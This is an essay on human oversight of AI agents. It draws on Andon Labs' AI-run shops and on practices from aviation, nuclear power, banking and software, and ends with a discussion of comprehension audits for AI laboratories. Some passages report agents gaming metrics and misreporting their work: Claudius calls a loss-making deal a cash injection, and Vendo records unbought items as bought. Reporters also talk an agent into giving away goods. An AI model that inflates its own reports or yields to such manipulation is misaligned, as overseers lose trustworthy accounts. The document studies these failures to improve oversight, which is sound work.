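In one case in Andon Labs' report, a customer asked an agent to include trust and business scores in every message. The agent then seemed more interested in high scores than in profit, which resembles surrogation, where human managers treat a measure as the goal itself. It sold store credit at $1 for every $50 of credit, and let one customer buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and pay with that same credit.

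When someone asked whether its promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It reported "massive customer loyalty and trust" and described the customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, although he had paid with his new credit. In the same message, it put the cost of the goods at about $493,345 and revenue at $40. The agent eventually cancelled the promotion's orders. Andon Labs finds that when its staff or well-meaning customers remind an agent of its profit goal, the agent often returns to pursuing it.

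Even good procedures and prompts did not make Claudius reliable with every kind of customer. Anthropic's employees had lost interest in tricking it, and an AI-run shop had come to seem normal. Anthropic therefore gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* control of the set-ups from both phases. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation, among other things. The calm weeks with employees had been a poor guide to how Claudius would handle people determined to trick it.

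### The attendance policy that Luna forgot

Procedures also stop helping if an agent loses track of them. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, hired staff and wrote an attendance policy.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action, because it had lost track of its own policy. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

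Andon Labs, quoted in Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026), said the late arrivals kept the shop closed for hours and cost it sales. Monitors in the shop display its sales to the dollar, but a morning without sales looks the same whether the door was locked or no customers wanted to buy anything. Luna had information about the lateness that an owner watching only the sales would have missed.

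The correction depended on someone at Andon Labs knowing the policy existed. If a company let an agent write its own rules and never read them, perhaps nobody would know which rule to ask about. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. The question about the worker's fit may also have suggested the answer, and Barmann thinks people seem to have led Luna to its decision. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

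Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it made most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and that revenue was growing. That was too soon to tell whether the growth was a trend or came from curious first visitors. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended, though he still called Luna a "decent manager". The shop evidently depends on some human judgement that Luna's instructions do not contain.

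But the staff could not run the shop without Luna. When two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, the agent was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails, and the mugs arrived broken. The Next Web presents this as a lesson about the agent's reliability, but it also concerns the test of correction, because people need permission as well as knowledge to keep an operation going without its agent.

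The shop was clearly losing money. It had lost around $13,000 by the time of Accounting Today's article, and in September about $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to an SFGATE report that Slashdot quotes. In December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) included a photograph of the shop's iPad, which displayed $26,247.21 without a label. If that is the money left, the shop has used up about $34,000 since September and can last roughly two more months at that rate. If it is total sales since April, the shop takes in about $3,400 a month, less than half its $7,500 rent.

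### Eggs without a stove

In the same month as the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

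The café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The remaining budget shows that the café was spending heavily, but neither figure shows that it bought eggs without having a stove to cook them. Even an owner who read the invoices might miss the mistake unless they knew there was no stove, because eggs are a normal purchase for a café.

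The staff's shelf was also an imperfect guide. It included 6,000 napkins, but the café drew 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. At one napkin per customer, the napkins would last 75 to 120 days, which is a lot to store but not absurd.

Some of Mona's mistakes burdened other people in ways that the café's accounts didn't show. A barista told reporters that Mona sent him messages at night, forgot his holiday requests and asked him to pay for purchases himself. Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders. It also sent the police an application for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison argues that a person should approve any action by such an agent that affects outsiders. This would also have let somebody at the café see Mona's mistakes regularly.

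The baristas found the wrong orders because they had to unpack them. Mistakes at a software company or an insurer, such as a wrongly refused claim, are harder to notice because they leave no physical goods for staff to handle.

### When good results become boring

Andon Labs' vending business has improved a great deal. In August 2025 the company reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Petersson doubted that people could do much better. He said the business had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". Petersson has an interest in promoting such agents, and his company has since opened a waiting list for a platform on which others can run their businesses. But Anthropic's employees also lost interest as Claudius improved.

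A good result can also hide a near miss. Before a conference in June, about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, to get supplies for the participants. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. Anyone checking only for on-time delivery would have counted this as a success, and Vendo's own notes would have supported that conclusion.

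These businesses are small experiments that attract publicity, and profit is not always their main concern. "We're not pushing sales," the San Francisco shop's lead employee says in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Researchers also watch them unusually closely. In 2025 Andon Labs could still check almost every customer conversation by hand, and used other AI models to search the agents' remaining output for misconduct. An ordinary company would probably notice less, but its agent might also make fewer mistakes because customers would be less eager to trick it.

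The models have changed too. Project Vend's second phase ended with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the iPad in the December photograph shows the name Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models would probably avoid many of these blunders, which would give business owners even less reason to read what the agents write.

### A founder who pressed OK

Xiankun Wu, the founder who ended up just pressing OK, runs a commercial startup called Kuse. According to Ganglani, more than 200 companies use Kuse's AI "employee", Junior, as a research analyst, sales representative or customer service agent, so Wu has experience with agents.

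His story is one founder's recollection at a conference. He gave no figures for his company's results and didn't describe any mistakes that got through his review, so we don't know whether the work he approved was good. He said that AI had influenced much of his life, including how he prepared for the conference.

When the company asked its AI for notes on the staff, the AI called Wu the "bottleneck of this company". In terms of speed, that may well have been true. Suppose agents deliver 60 results a day and he needs 15 minutes to review each one properly. In an eight-hour day he can approve 32, and the other 28 have to wait. If he presses OK without reading them, all 60 go through, and the company's count of finished tasks nearly doubles.

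## Practices from industries that must keep people able to take over

Xiankun Wu never had to show that he understood the work he approved. Airline pilots and nuclear operators have to pass regular tests even when nothing has gone wrong, because people could die if they cannot take over from automatic systems. Banks, software companies and manufacturers also have ways to test or exercise their staff's understanding while results are good. None of these practices was designed for AI agents, so applying them to an AI-run operation is an inference.

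### Flying by hand

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimates that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time. Government auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Only two of the nine had analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it made an exception for "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

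Pilots' own accounts of their hand flying were not a reliable guide to their skill. The auditors cite a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The group needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standards, but with only basic instruments they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre. Official checks could miss the problem too. One pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

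Pilots who fly with automation seem to lose their thinking skills before their handling skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, and recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly switched off the warnings. They also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without it and without the display that shows pilots how to steer.

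The evidence on aircraft handling is mixed. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study of 126 airline pilots, concluded that automation does erode fine-motor skills. For office work, the loss of mental skills matters more.

A 2013 FAA rule gave airlines until 2019 to add more hand-flying to simulator training, including arrivals, departures and recovery from a stall. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is advisory, encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand on ordinary flights. It warns that many standard exercises may not measure pilots' real skill because pilots know them so well, and it recommends adding unexpected ones. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

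Good evidence shows that unused skills decline, but there is less evidence that these measures have restored them. When the auditors reported, the FAA had not checked whether its earlier advice to hand-fly more had made any difference. Hand-flying practice also takes simulator time, and captains have to judge when the weather and traffic make it a bad idea.

The furniture retailer could similarly have someone schedule deliveries by hand on a quiet day and record how often this happens. The person would need to work out the plan themselves, because typing in the agent's draft exercises the wrong skill. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons keep up their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically.

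### Requalifying to run a reactor

Nuclear operators in the United States must pass regular tests to keep their licences, however good their record. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a training programme that lasts at most two years. The operating test covers both what operators do and whether they understand it. Operators must also practise handling a long list of events, on a simulator if necessary. They practise some, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year and others, such as the malfunction of an automatic control system, every two years.

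Operators must also do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before they can return.

Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter come to a little over four hours a week. If the furniture retailer kept three people in practice as delivery schedulers at that rate, they would spend about 13 hours a week on it in total, or roughly a third of a full-time job. The retailer could reasonably manage with less. But it might overlook the requirement that someone qualified supervise returning operators. If all the retailer's schedulers get out of practice at the same time, none of them can retrain the others.

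The best evidence for requalification comes from a period when federal examiners tested nuclear plant operators directly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994), the share of operators who passed rose from 83% to 91% by 1991. Examiners judged 10 of the first 79 training programmes unsatisfactory (13%), and 6 of the next 120 (5%). These results do not show that the plants became safer, and some of the improvement may have come from trainers learning what examiners wanted. But the tests did find real weaknesses, and Vermont's officials credited them with exposing an unsatisfactory programme at the Vermont Yankee plant.

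In 1994 the Commission stopped examining every operator, because its examiners were largely repeating tests that the plants already carried out. It switched to inspecting the plants' programmes, typically with two inspectors on site for a week, and kept the right to examine operators if it lost confidence in a plant. The State of Illinois objected that quality was unlikely to last without regular independent tests. The cheaper arrangement seems a sensible start for an ordinary company, whose managers could test their own staff while an outsider observes some of the tests.

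Bodkin and colleagues point out that the comparison with nuclear operators is limited, because those operators learn about engineered systems that rest on well-understood theory, while AI systems are less well understood and change often. A scheduler who practises planning deliveries by hand avoids much of this difficulty, because vans and warehouses change less often than models do, but practice in diagnosing the agent's faults would go out of date sooner.

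### Challenging a bank's models

Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay. In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or that banks misuse them. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which means that people other than a model's developers critically examine its assumptions and can get it changed.

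The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026 but kept the idea. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. They examine the model's design, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as products and markets change. They normally do a first review before the bank uses the model, so they don't have to wait for a bad result. The guidance also warns that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose.

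All three qualities may be hard to find in one person. At the furniture retailer, the agent's supplier has expertise but not independence. The finance director has independence and standing but may know little about deliveries. The staff at Commonwealth Bank knew that calls were rising, but had so little standing that they had to take their challenge to a tribunal. A company could pair a knowledgeable employee with a senior person from outside the department, and let either of them delay a change to the agent.

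Validation can become a formality, as a failure at JPMorgan Chase shows. In January 2012, less than a year after the original guidance, the bank's reviewers approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives. The bank later lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio. Its own inquiry found that staff copied data by hand into the model's spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The overall benefit of validation is hard to measure, because one case does not show how often it fails and banks rarely publish the mistakes it prevents. The cost is clearer, because a bank has to pay skilled people to question models they did not build. The regulators expect the 2026 guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

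The new guidance excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that uses AI agents has to decide for itself how to control them. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of such AI. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

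Even so, a company can apply much of the method to an agent. The travel insurer, for example, could compare its agent's refusals with the results of customers' appeals. Examining the design is harder, because the insurer probably rents the underlying model and cannot see how its developer built it. Under the guidance, banks should understand and monitor models from outside suppliers too, even when the supplier keeps the code secret.

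### Breaking a system on purpose

Software companies can measure recovery time even when nothing has broken, by causing a failure themselves and timing how long people take to deal with it. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes an internal service called Chubby that failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it. When Chubby did fail, those products failed too. Google therefore began checking each quarter whether Chubby had been more reliable than its target. If it had, engineers took it down on purpose, so that teams discovered their dependence on it during a controlled failure instead of a real one. Chubby's good record had encouraged the dependence that made its failures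 so damaging, and the same could happen to a company whose AI agent rarely fails.

The furniture retailer could try this with a copy of its agent and some invented orders. One employee secretly gives the copy last week's stock records and tells the others only that they are handling an ordinary day's orders. The employee then records when somebody notices the false delivery dates, when somebody correctly identifies the cause, and when the dates are right again. If the team notices after two hours and restores the old settings ten minutes later, but takes two days to find the cause, reporting only the recovery time of two hours and ten minutes would hide the team's main weakness, which is diagnosis.

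Most of the evidence for these exercises comes from the companies that run them, and few have compared teams that practise with similar teams that don't. The exercises can also cause real damage, as Knight Capital found when test data from one of them stayed in use. Using invented orders on a separate copy of the system limits that danger but makes the exercise less realistic. People can also plant only the faults they think of, and probably no one at Knight would have thought to test the long-disused Power Peg code.

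### Watching the work and doing it by hand

According to a well-known story, Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, used to draw a chalk circle on the factory floor and make a manager stand in it for hours to watch the work. Toyota still expects managers to go and see a problem for themselves before deciding what to do about it.

Toyota has also taken some work back from machines. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workspaces in its Japanese factories where people did jobs by hand. At one plant, workers hammered glowing metal into crankshafts, a job that machines normally do. Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran who led the effort, argued that people need the skill before they can teach a machine. Toyota kept its robots and used the hand work to find ways to improve the automated process. What the workers learned reportedly helped Toyota waste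 about 10% less material in making crankshafts and shorten the production line by 96%. These are Toyota's own figures, and other improvements may have contributed to the gains.

Managers may achieve little by only watching front-line work. In a randomised study published in 2015, Anita Tucker and Sara Singer had senior managers at 19 American hospitals observe front-line work and ask staff for ideas over 18 months. On average, the programme made performance worse. It did better where staff started with problems that were easy to solve and where a senior manager was responsible for getting them solved. Staff may well become discouraged if they point out problems to a visiting manager and then see nothing change.

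An AI agent has no factory floor to visit, and a manager who reads its logs sees only what it recorded. The retailer's manager could instead follow one order from the customer's first message to the unloading of the van. In the warehouse, she might learn why nobody can load wardrobes on a Friday, which may not be in the logs. She could also ask an employee to answer 20 enquiries without the agent and list any information they use that the agent does not receive. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over three hours, and each item on the list could help to improve the agent.

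### A name behind each agent

Companies often respond to the risks of AI by making one person responsible for each agent. Ganglani reports that a Cisco managing director asked, "Who's the human behind the agent?" Having such a person is useful because somebody has to answer complaints and decide when to switch the agent off. Accountability can also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more and were less likely to trust it blindly.

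But people can check more only if they have the time. Suppose the travel insurer makes a manager responsible for its claims agent and gives her two hours a month to review its work. At three minutes a claim, she can read 40 of the 20,000 decisions. If she picks them at random, about two will be unusual claims, which the agent gets wrong half the time. She can expect to see one or two of the agent's 690 mistakes.

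More time would not help an owner much if she could not recognise a wrong decision. Wu had the authority to reject his agents' work and the experience to judge it, but he still ended up pressing OK. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Naming an owner mainly determines who will be blamed if the company does not also give her time, knowledge and the power to stop the agent.

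Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, notice odd behaviour, override decisions and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

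Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is less clear about how much overseers have to understand. Article 14 does not require anyone to test them. A company could therefore provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button, and still have an overseer who cannot explain last month's results.

These duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed their planned August start. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. The furniture retailer's customer service agent would probably not count as high-risk, so for many AI-run operations this kind of review will remain optional.

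### An illustrative monthly review

The furniture retailer could combine several of these practices in one monthly review of its agent. The version below is an untested illustration. The participants are the customer service manager, a delivery scheduler, a warehouse supervisor and someone from finance who does not report to the manager. None of them uses AI during the review.

| Step | What people do | Time |
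|---|---|---|
| Predict | Write down what they expect the figures to be before anyone shows them | 10 minutes, all four |
| Explain odd cases | Read 12 cases and say why the agent acted as it did | 60 minutes, all four |
| Challenge one assumption | Choose something they believe about the agent and check it against independent records | 30 minutes, all four |
| Work without the agent | Schedule one morning's deliveries by hand | 3 hours, one person |

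With another hour for someone to choose the cases, the review takes just under eleven hours of staff time a month.

The manager has to predict the figure before she sees it, because almost any figure seems obvious afterward. She should also predict something that is likely to change. The resolution rate has barely moved for months, so anyone can forecast it well by repeating last month's figure. But when the retailer cuts its return period to thirty days, she might predict that the rate will fall by four points that month. If it falls by only one, she has a reason to check the records, and she may find that far fewer customers were returning furniture after thirty days than she thought.

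The person from finance chooses the odd cases, because if the agent chose them, people would see only the cases it classified as odd. Four could be the month's largest refunds, and four could come from customers who wrote again within a week after the agent marked their case as resolved. The last four should be random, because the most important odd cases may be of a kind nobody has thought to look for. For each case, the group agrees on an explanation, then checks it against the agent's instructions and the records the agent used.

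The assumption might be that the agent checks the stock before it promises a delivery date. The warehouse supervisor can compare 50 promises with the warehouse's own log. If three of the promised items were out of stock at the time, the group knows what to investigate next, even though the resolution rate is on target. This part of the review also comes close to meeting Simons's conditions for interactive control, because people from different departments question the data and one another.

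In the last step, the scheduler plans the deliveries before she sees the agent's plan, and then compares the two. If they differ, either she has forgotten something or the agent lacks some information. A different person should do this each month so that the knowledge does not depend on one employee. Twice a year, the retailer could replace this step with an exercise that uses invented orders and a planted fault.

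The review could easily become another routine approval, especially if the same four people go easy on one another. That is one reason to have outsiders examine staff, as comprehension audits do for AI developers. Failing the review should also have consequences. The retailer might decide in advance that if the four cannot explain three of the twelve cases, the agent gets no new powers until they can.

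## Comprehension audits: testing whether people understand the AI's work

In a comprehension audit, outsiders judge how well staff understand the AI's work, unlike in the furniture retailer's monthly review, where four colleagues judge their own understanding of the agent. The auditors can delay a release if the staff responsible cannot explain it. Bodkin and colleagues proposed these audits in October 2026 for frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable models. They know of no other published scheme for checking such laboratories that makes further development depend on whether staff understand the work.

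### What staff have to explain

Auditors examine a "contribution", a meaningful piece of research or development that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs. It could be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new set of training data, or a change in how the laboratory trains its models. One contribution may include hundreds of commits or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

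The depth of understanding required depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, how the team went about the work |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | Models' inner workings, root causes of their behaviour |

For each important question, at least one of the people responsible must have an adequate answer. A large team can realistically meet this standard, but it could do so without anyone knowing how the parts fit together. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) defines collective understanding more strictly. Members must also be able to find and combine one another's expertise, examine disagreements, and keep doing so when people leave.

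If an expert leaves, the audit gives colleagues who continue to build on that person's work a fixed period to learn it, such as two months for an important system. Auditors could ask questions that cross two people's areas to test whether what each person understands fits together.

### The six stages

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with expert technical knowledge learn the laboratory's systems and methods, much as a new engineer would.
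2. **Monitoring.** They follow experiments, code changes and planned releases, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. **Selection.** They choose contributions within a fixed budget, some at random and others because the work is important or seems poorly reviewed.
4. **Audit.** They study a contribution, question the people responsible and write a graded report.
5. **Response.** The team can appeal, and the laboratory has to correct any serious gaps.
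6. **Strategic updates.** Auditors and the board that oversees them look for trends and revise the grading criteria.

Auditors prepare without telling the team. Unless they chose the contribution at random, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why if they find good evidence of understanding or think the risk is low. Otherwise, they call a meeting with too little notice for the team to fill gaps in its understanding. If the team doesn't meet in time, its work is on hold until it does.

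The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or write an answer. Auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, so staff have to say if they learned something after that.

Bodkin and colleagues include an invented example, drafted by Claude, about a five-person team that built a system to try many training settings and automatically pass the best-scoring model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and justifies combining several test results into one score. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that ends early.

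The leader thinks the system leaves an unfinished run out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the system replaces the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first partly because of scores for tests it didn't complete. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. A fixed list of questions might have missed the problem, because the leader's earlier answers were good.

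### Grades and consequences

A team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fills a less important gap in its understanding by a deadline. A team with even one critical gap fails. The laboratory must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw the affected releases. These restrictions stay in force during an appeal.

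A team does not fail the audit for poor scientific judgement. In another invented case, an engineer notices a six-point swing in a test result, reruns the test and gets a normal result. The engineer leaves out the first run without finding the cause of the swing, and later admits to the auditor that this was not justified. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer knew what had happened and could reason about it.

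This distinction gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but it is subtle. If someone can't justify leaving out a result, another auditor could reasonably treat that as a gap in understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature.

### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. As with the insurer's claims, the chance that n randomly chosen contributions all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability D, auditors need:

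1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ D

Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of contributions would fail and auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, n must be at least −4.605 / −0.2877, or 16.01, so they need 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, n must be at least −4.605 / −0.0513, or 89.8, so they need 90.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
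|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The total number of contributions does not appear in the formula, which is a great advantage when agents produce more than people can read. If agents make a laboratory ten times as productive and 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits still have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But if 500 of 2,000 contributions would fail, 17 audits find only about four of them. Audits can warn a laboratory that its staff are losing track of the work, but they leave most of it unchecked.

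If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, there is a 42% chance that all 17 audits pass. After 17 passes, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%.

The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random. They may find problems sooner if they choose suspicious ones, but the results then exaggerate the laboratory's overall failure rate. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want random and suspicion-based audits reported separately.

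It also assumes that the results are independent, which may be hard to achieve. Auditors have to learn each team's systems, so they could save time by auditing the same team several times. Suppose a laboratory has 20 equally productive teams, and five understand none of their work while the other 15 understand all of theirs. If auditors choose 17 contributions from the whole laboratory, they have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If they take all 17 from four randomly chosen teams, the chance falls to 72%, because they may not pick any of the five.

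Finally, the auditors must recognise a failure when they see one. If they recognise only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Bodkin and colleagues build on a proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, for a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people still approve the AI's work, but their oversight is empty. The minimum depends on a person's role, and consists of three abilities:

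- finding errors in output that looks plausible
- reconstructing the reasoning behind the output under time pressure
- recognising when to stop and refer the matter to someone else

Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another, but people do not need to be able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer, for example, can forget a language's exact syntax but must know what assumptions a program depends on and how it can fail.

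Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly, because AI makes up for people's lack of understanding until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they do not measure a threshold or say where one lies. In an experiment by Oertel's team, people missed more errors in programs written with AI than in their own, and more still in unfamiliar ones, which looks more like a gradual decline. Even if the decline is gradual, a company can set a minimum level of understanding, just as a driving test has a pass mark.

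Lin and colleagues want organisations to test people periodically without AI help. Programmers could diagnose a planted bug, and doctors could review a patient chart with deliberate errors. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this proposal has no audit process with binding consequences, so their own proposal adds one.

But a planted bug tests whether staff can find and fix a fault, which their audit largely leaves out. Staff have to explain how a system works and how it fails, but they don't have to repair it or predict the result of a change. A team could pass and still need three days to trace a fault. Auditors could plant a fault in some audits to test this too.

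### Would audits make people more careful?

Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to try harder to understand their work if auditors may question them about it. They base this expectation on a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier's team about accountability and automation bias, which is people's tendency to follow a machine's cues instead of looking for information themselves.

An experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, shows how strong this bias can be. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. Students with the aid scored higher overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without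 the aid missed only 0.18 of the same six.

The evidence that accountability cures this is weaker than Bodkin and colleagues suggest. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in simulated flights and found that varying how accountable they were for their performance had no significant effect. Only a later analysis showed that pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also reports the benefit among people who felt accountable.

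Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a laboratory can't get a careless engineer to check more by announcing an audit.

Other experiments on accountability have had conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. In the hiring experiment in *Check the box!*, people told they were responsible for the decision checked the applicants' details about as much as the control group did.

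More checking does not guarantee that people notice more errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which people looked at information that exposed an automated system's error and still missed it.

None of these experiments required people to explain a piece of work to an expert. The memory experiments by Grinschgl's team are probably more encouraging for audits, because people who expected a test remembered much more of what they had done with an external aid.

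The pilots in Mosier's experiment also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that never appeared. This could be a problem for auditors who ask what a team understood when it approved work weeks earlier. An engineer may honestly recall a check that never took place, so auditors need records made at the time of the approval.

### Coaching, gaming and the auditors' own knowledge

The audit is meant to make engineers study everything they release, because auditors might ask about it, but engineers could instead memorise an agent's summary and recite it. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and follow-up questions to expose this, and auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating. These measures should work fairly well against a memorised summary. They are less useful against polished paperwork, because auditors may count missing documentation against a team and an agent can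 write it in minutes.

A laboratory could also start to treat the pass rate as the goal. Its managers might send only their most fluent speakers to meetings or press auditors to be lenient before a launch. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors require other people who did the work to attend, and would have a review board compare standards between auditors. They also favour mandatory external audits in which the laboratory does not choose its auditor. They admit that few organisations are qualified for now, and that these depend on laboratories' voluntary cooperation, so it is doubtful that such auditors would dare to fail a laboratory.

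Their proposal protects individuals from punishment for a failed audit, so they have less reason to bluff. That may be hard to enforce, because an engineer whose answer delays a major launch could lose colleagues' trust without any formal penalty. Lin and colleagues warn that people will give formulaic answers to such checks if their employer rewards only speed, and recommend giving staff credit for time spent on verification.

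Auditors also have to understand a lot of AI-written material. They may use AI to prepare, but must run the meeting and justify their grades from their own knowledge. If an AI summary leaves out how the system handles unfinished runs, an auditor who relies on it probably won't ask about them. The review board is supposed to look for auditors who depend too much on AI. It could also test auditors by occasionally giving them a contribution with a known flaw and checking whether their questions uncover it.

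Automatic monitoring would take less staff time than meetings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of oversight from how people interact with an agent. Bodkin and colleagues would use similar data to decide what to audit, but not to certify that people understand the work. In their example of the failed team, every measure of the review process looked good.

### Cost and delay

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take two external auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory's staff about 150, not counting the staff's work on onboarding and access. That comes to roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which a large laboratory could easily manage.

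Delay may be a bigger drawback. The two auditors would complete about two audits a week, and agents could build a lot on a contribution before anyone examines it. A failed audit would then hold up every release that depends on that contribution, while competitors carry on. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead laboratories to weaken the audits, and think rules that bind all laboratories would be the strongest remedy.

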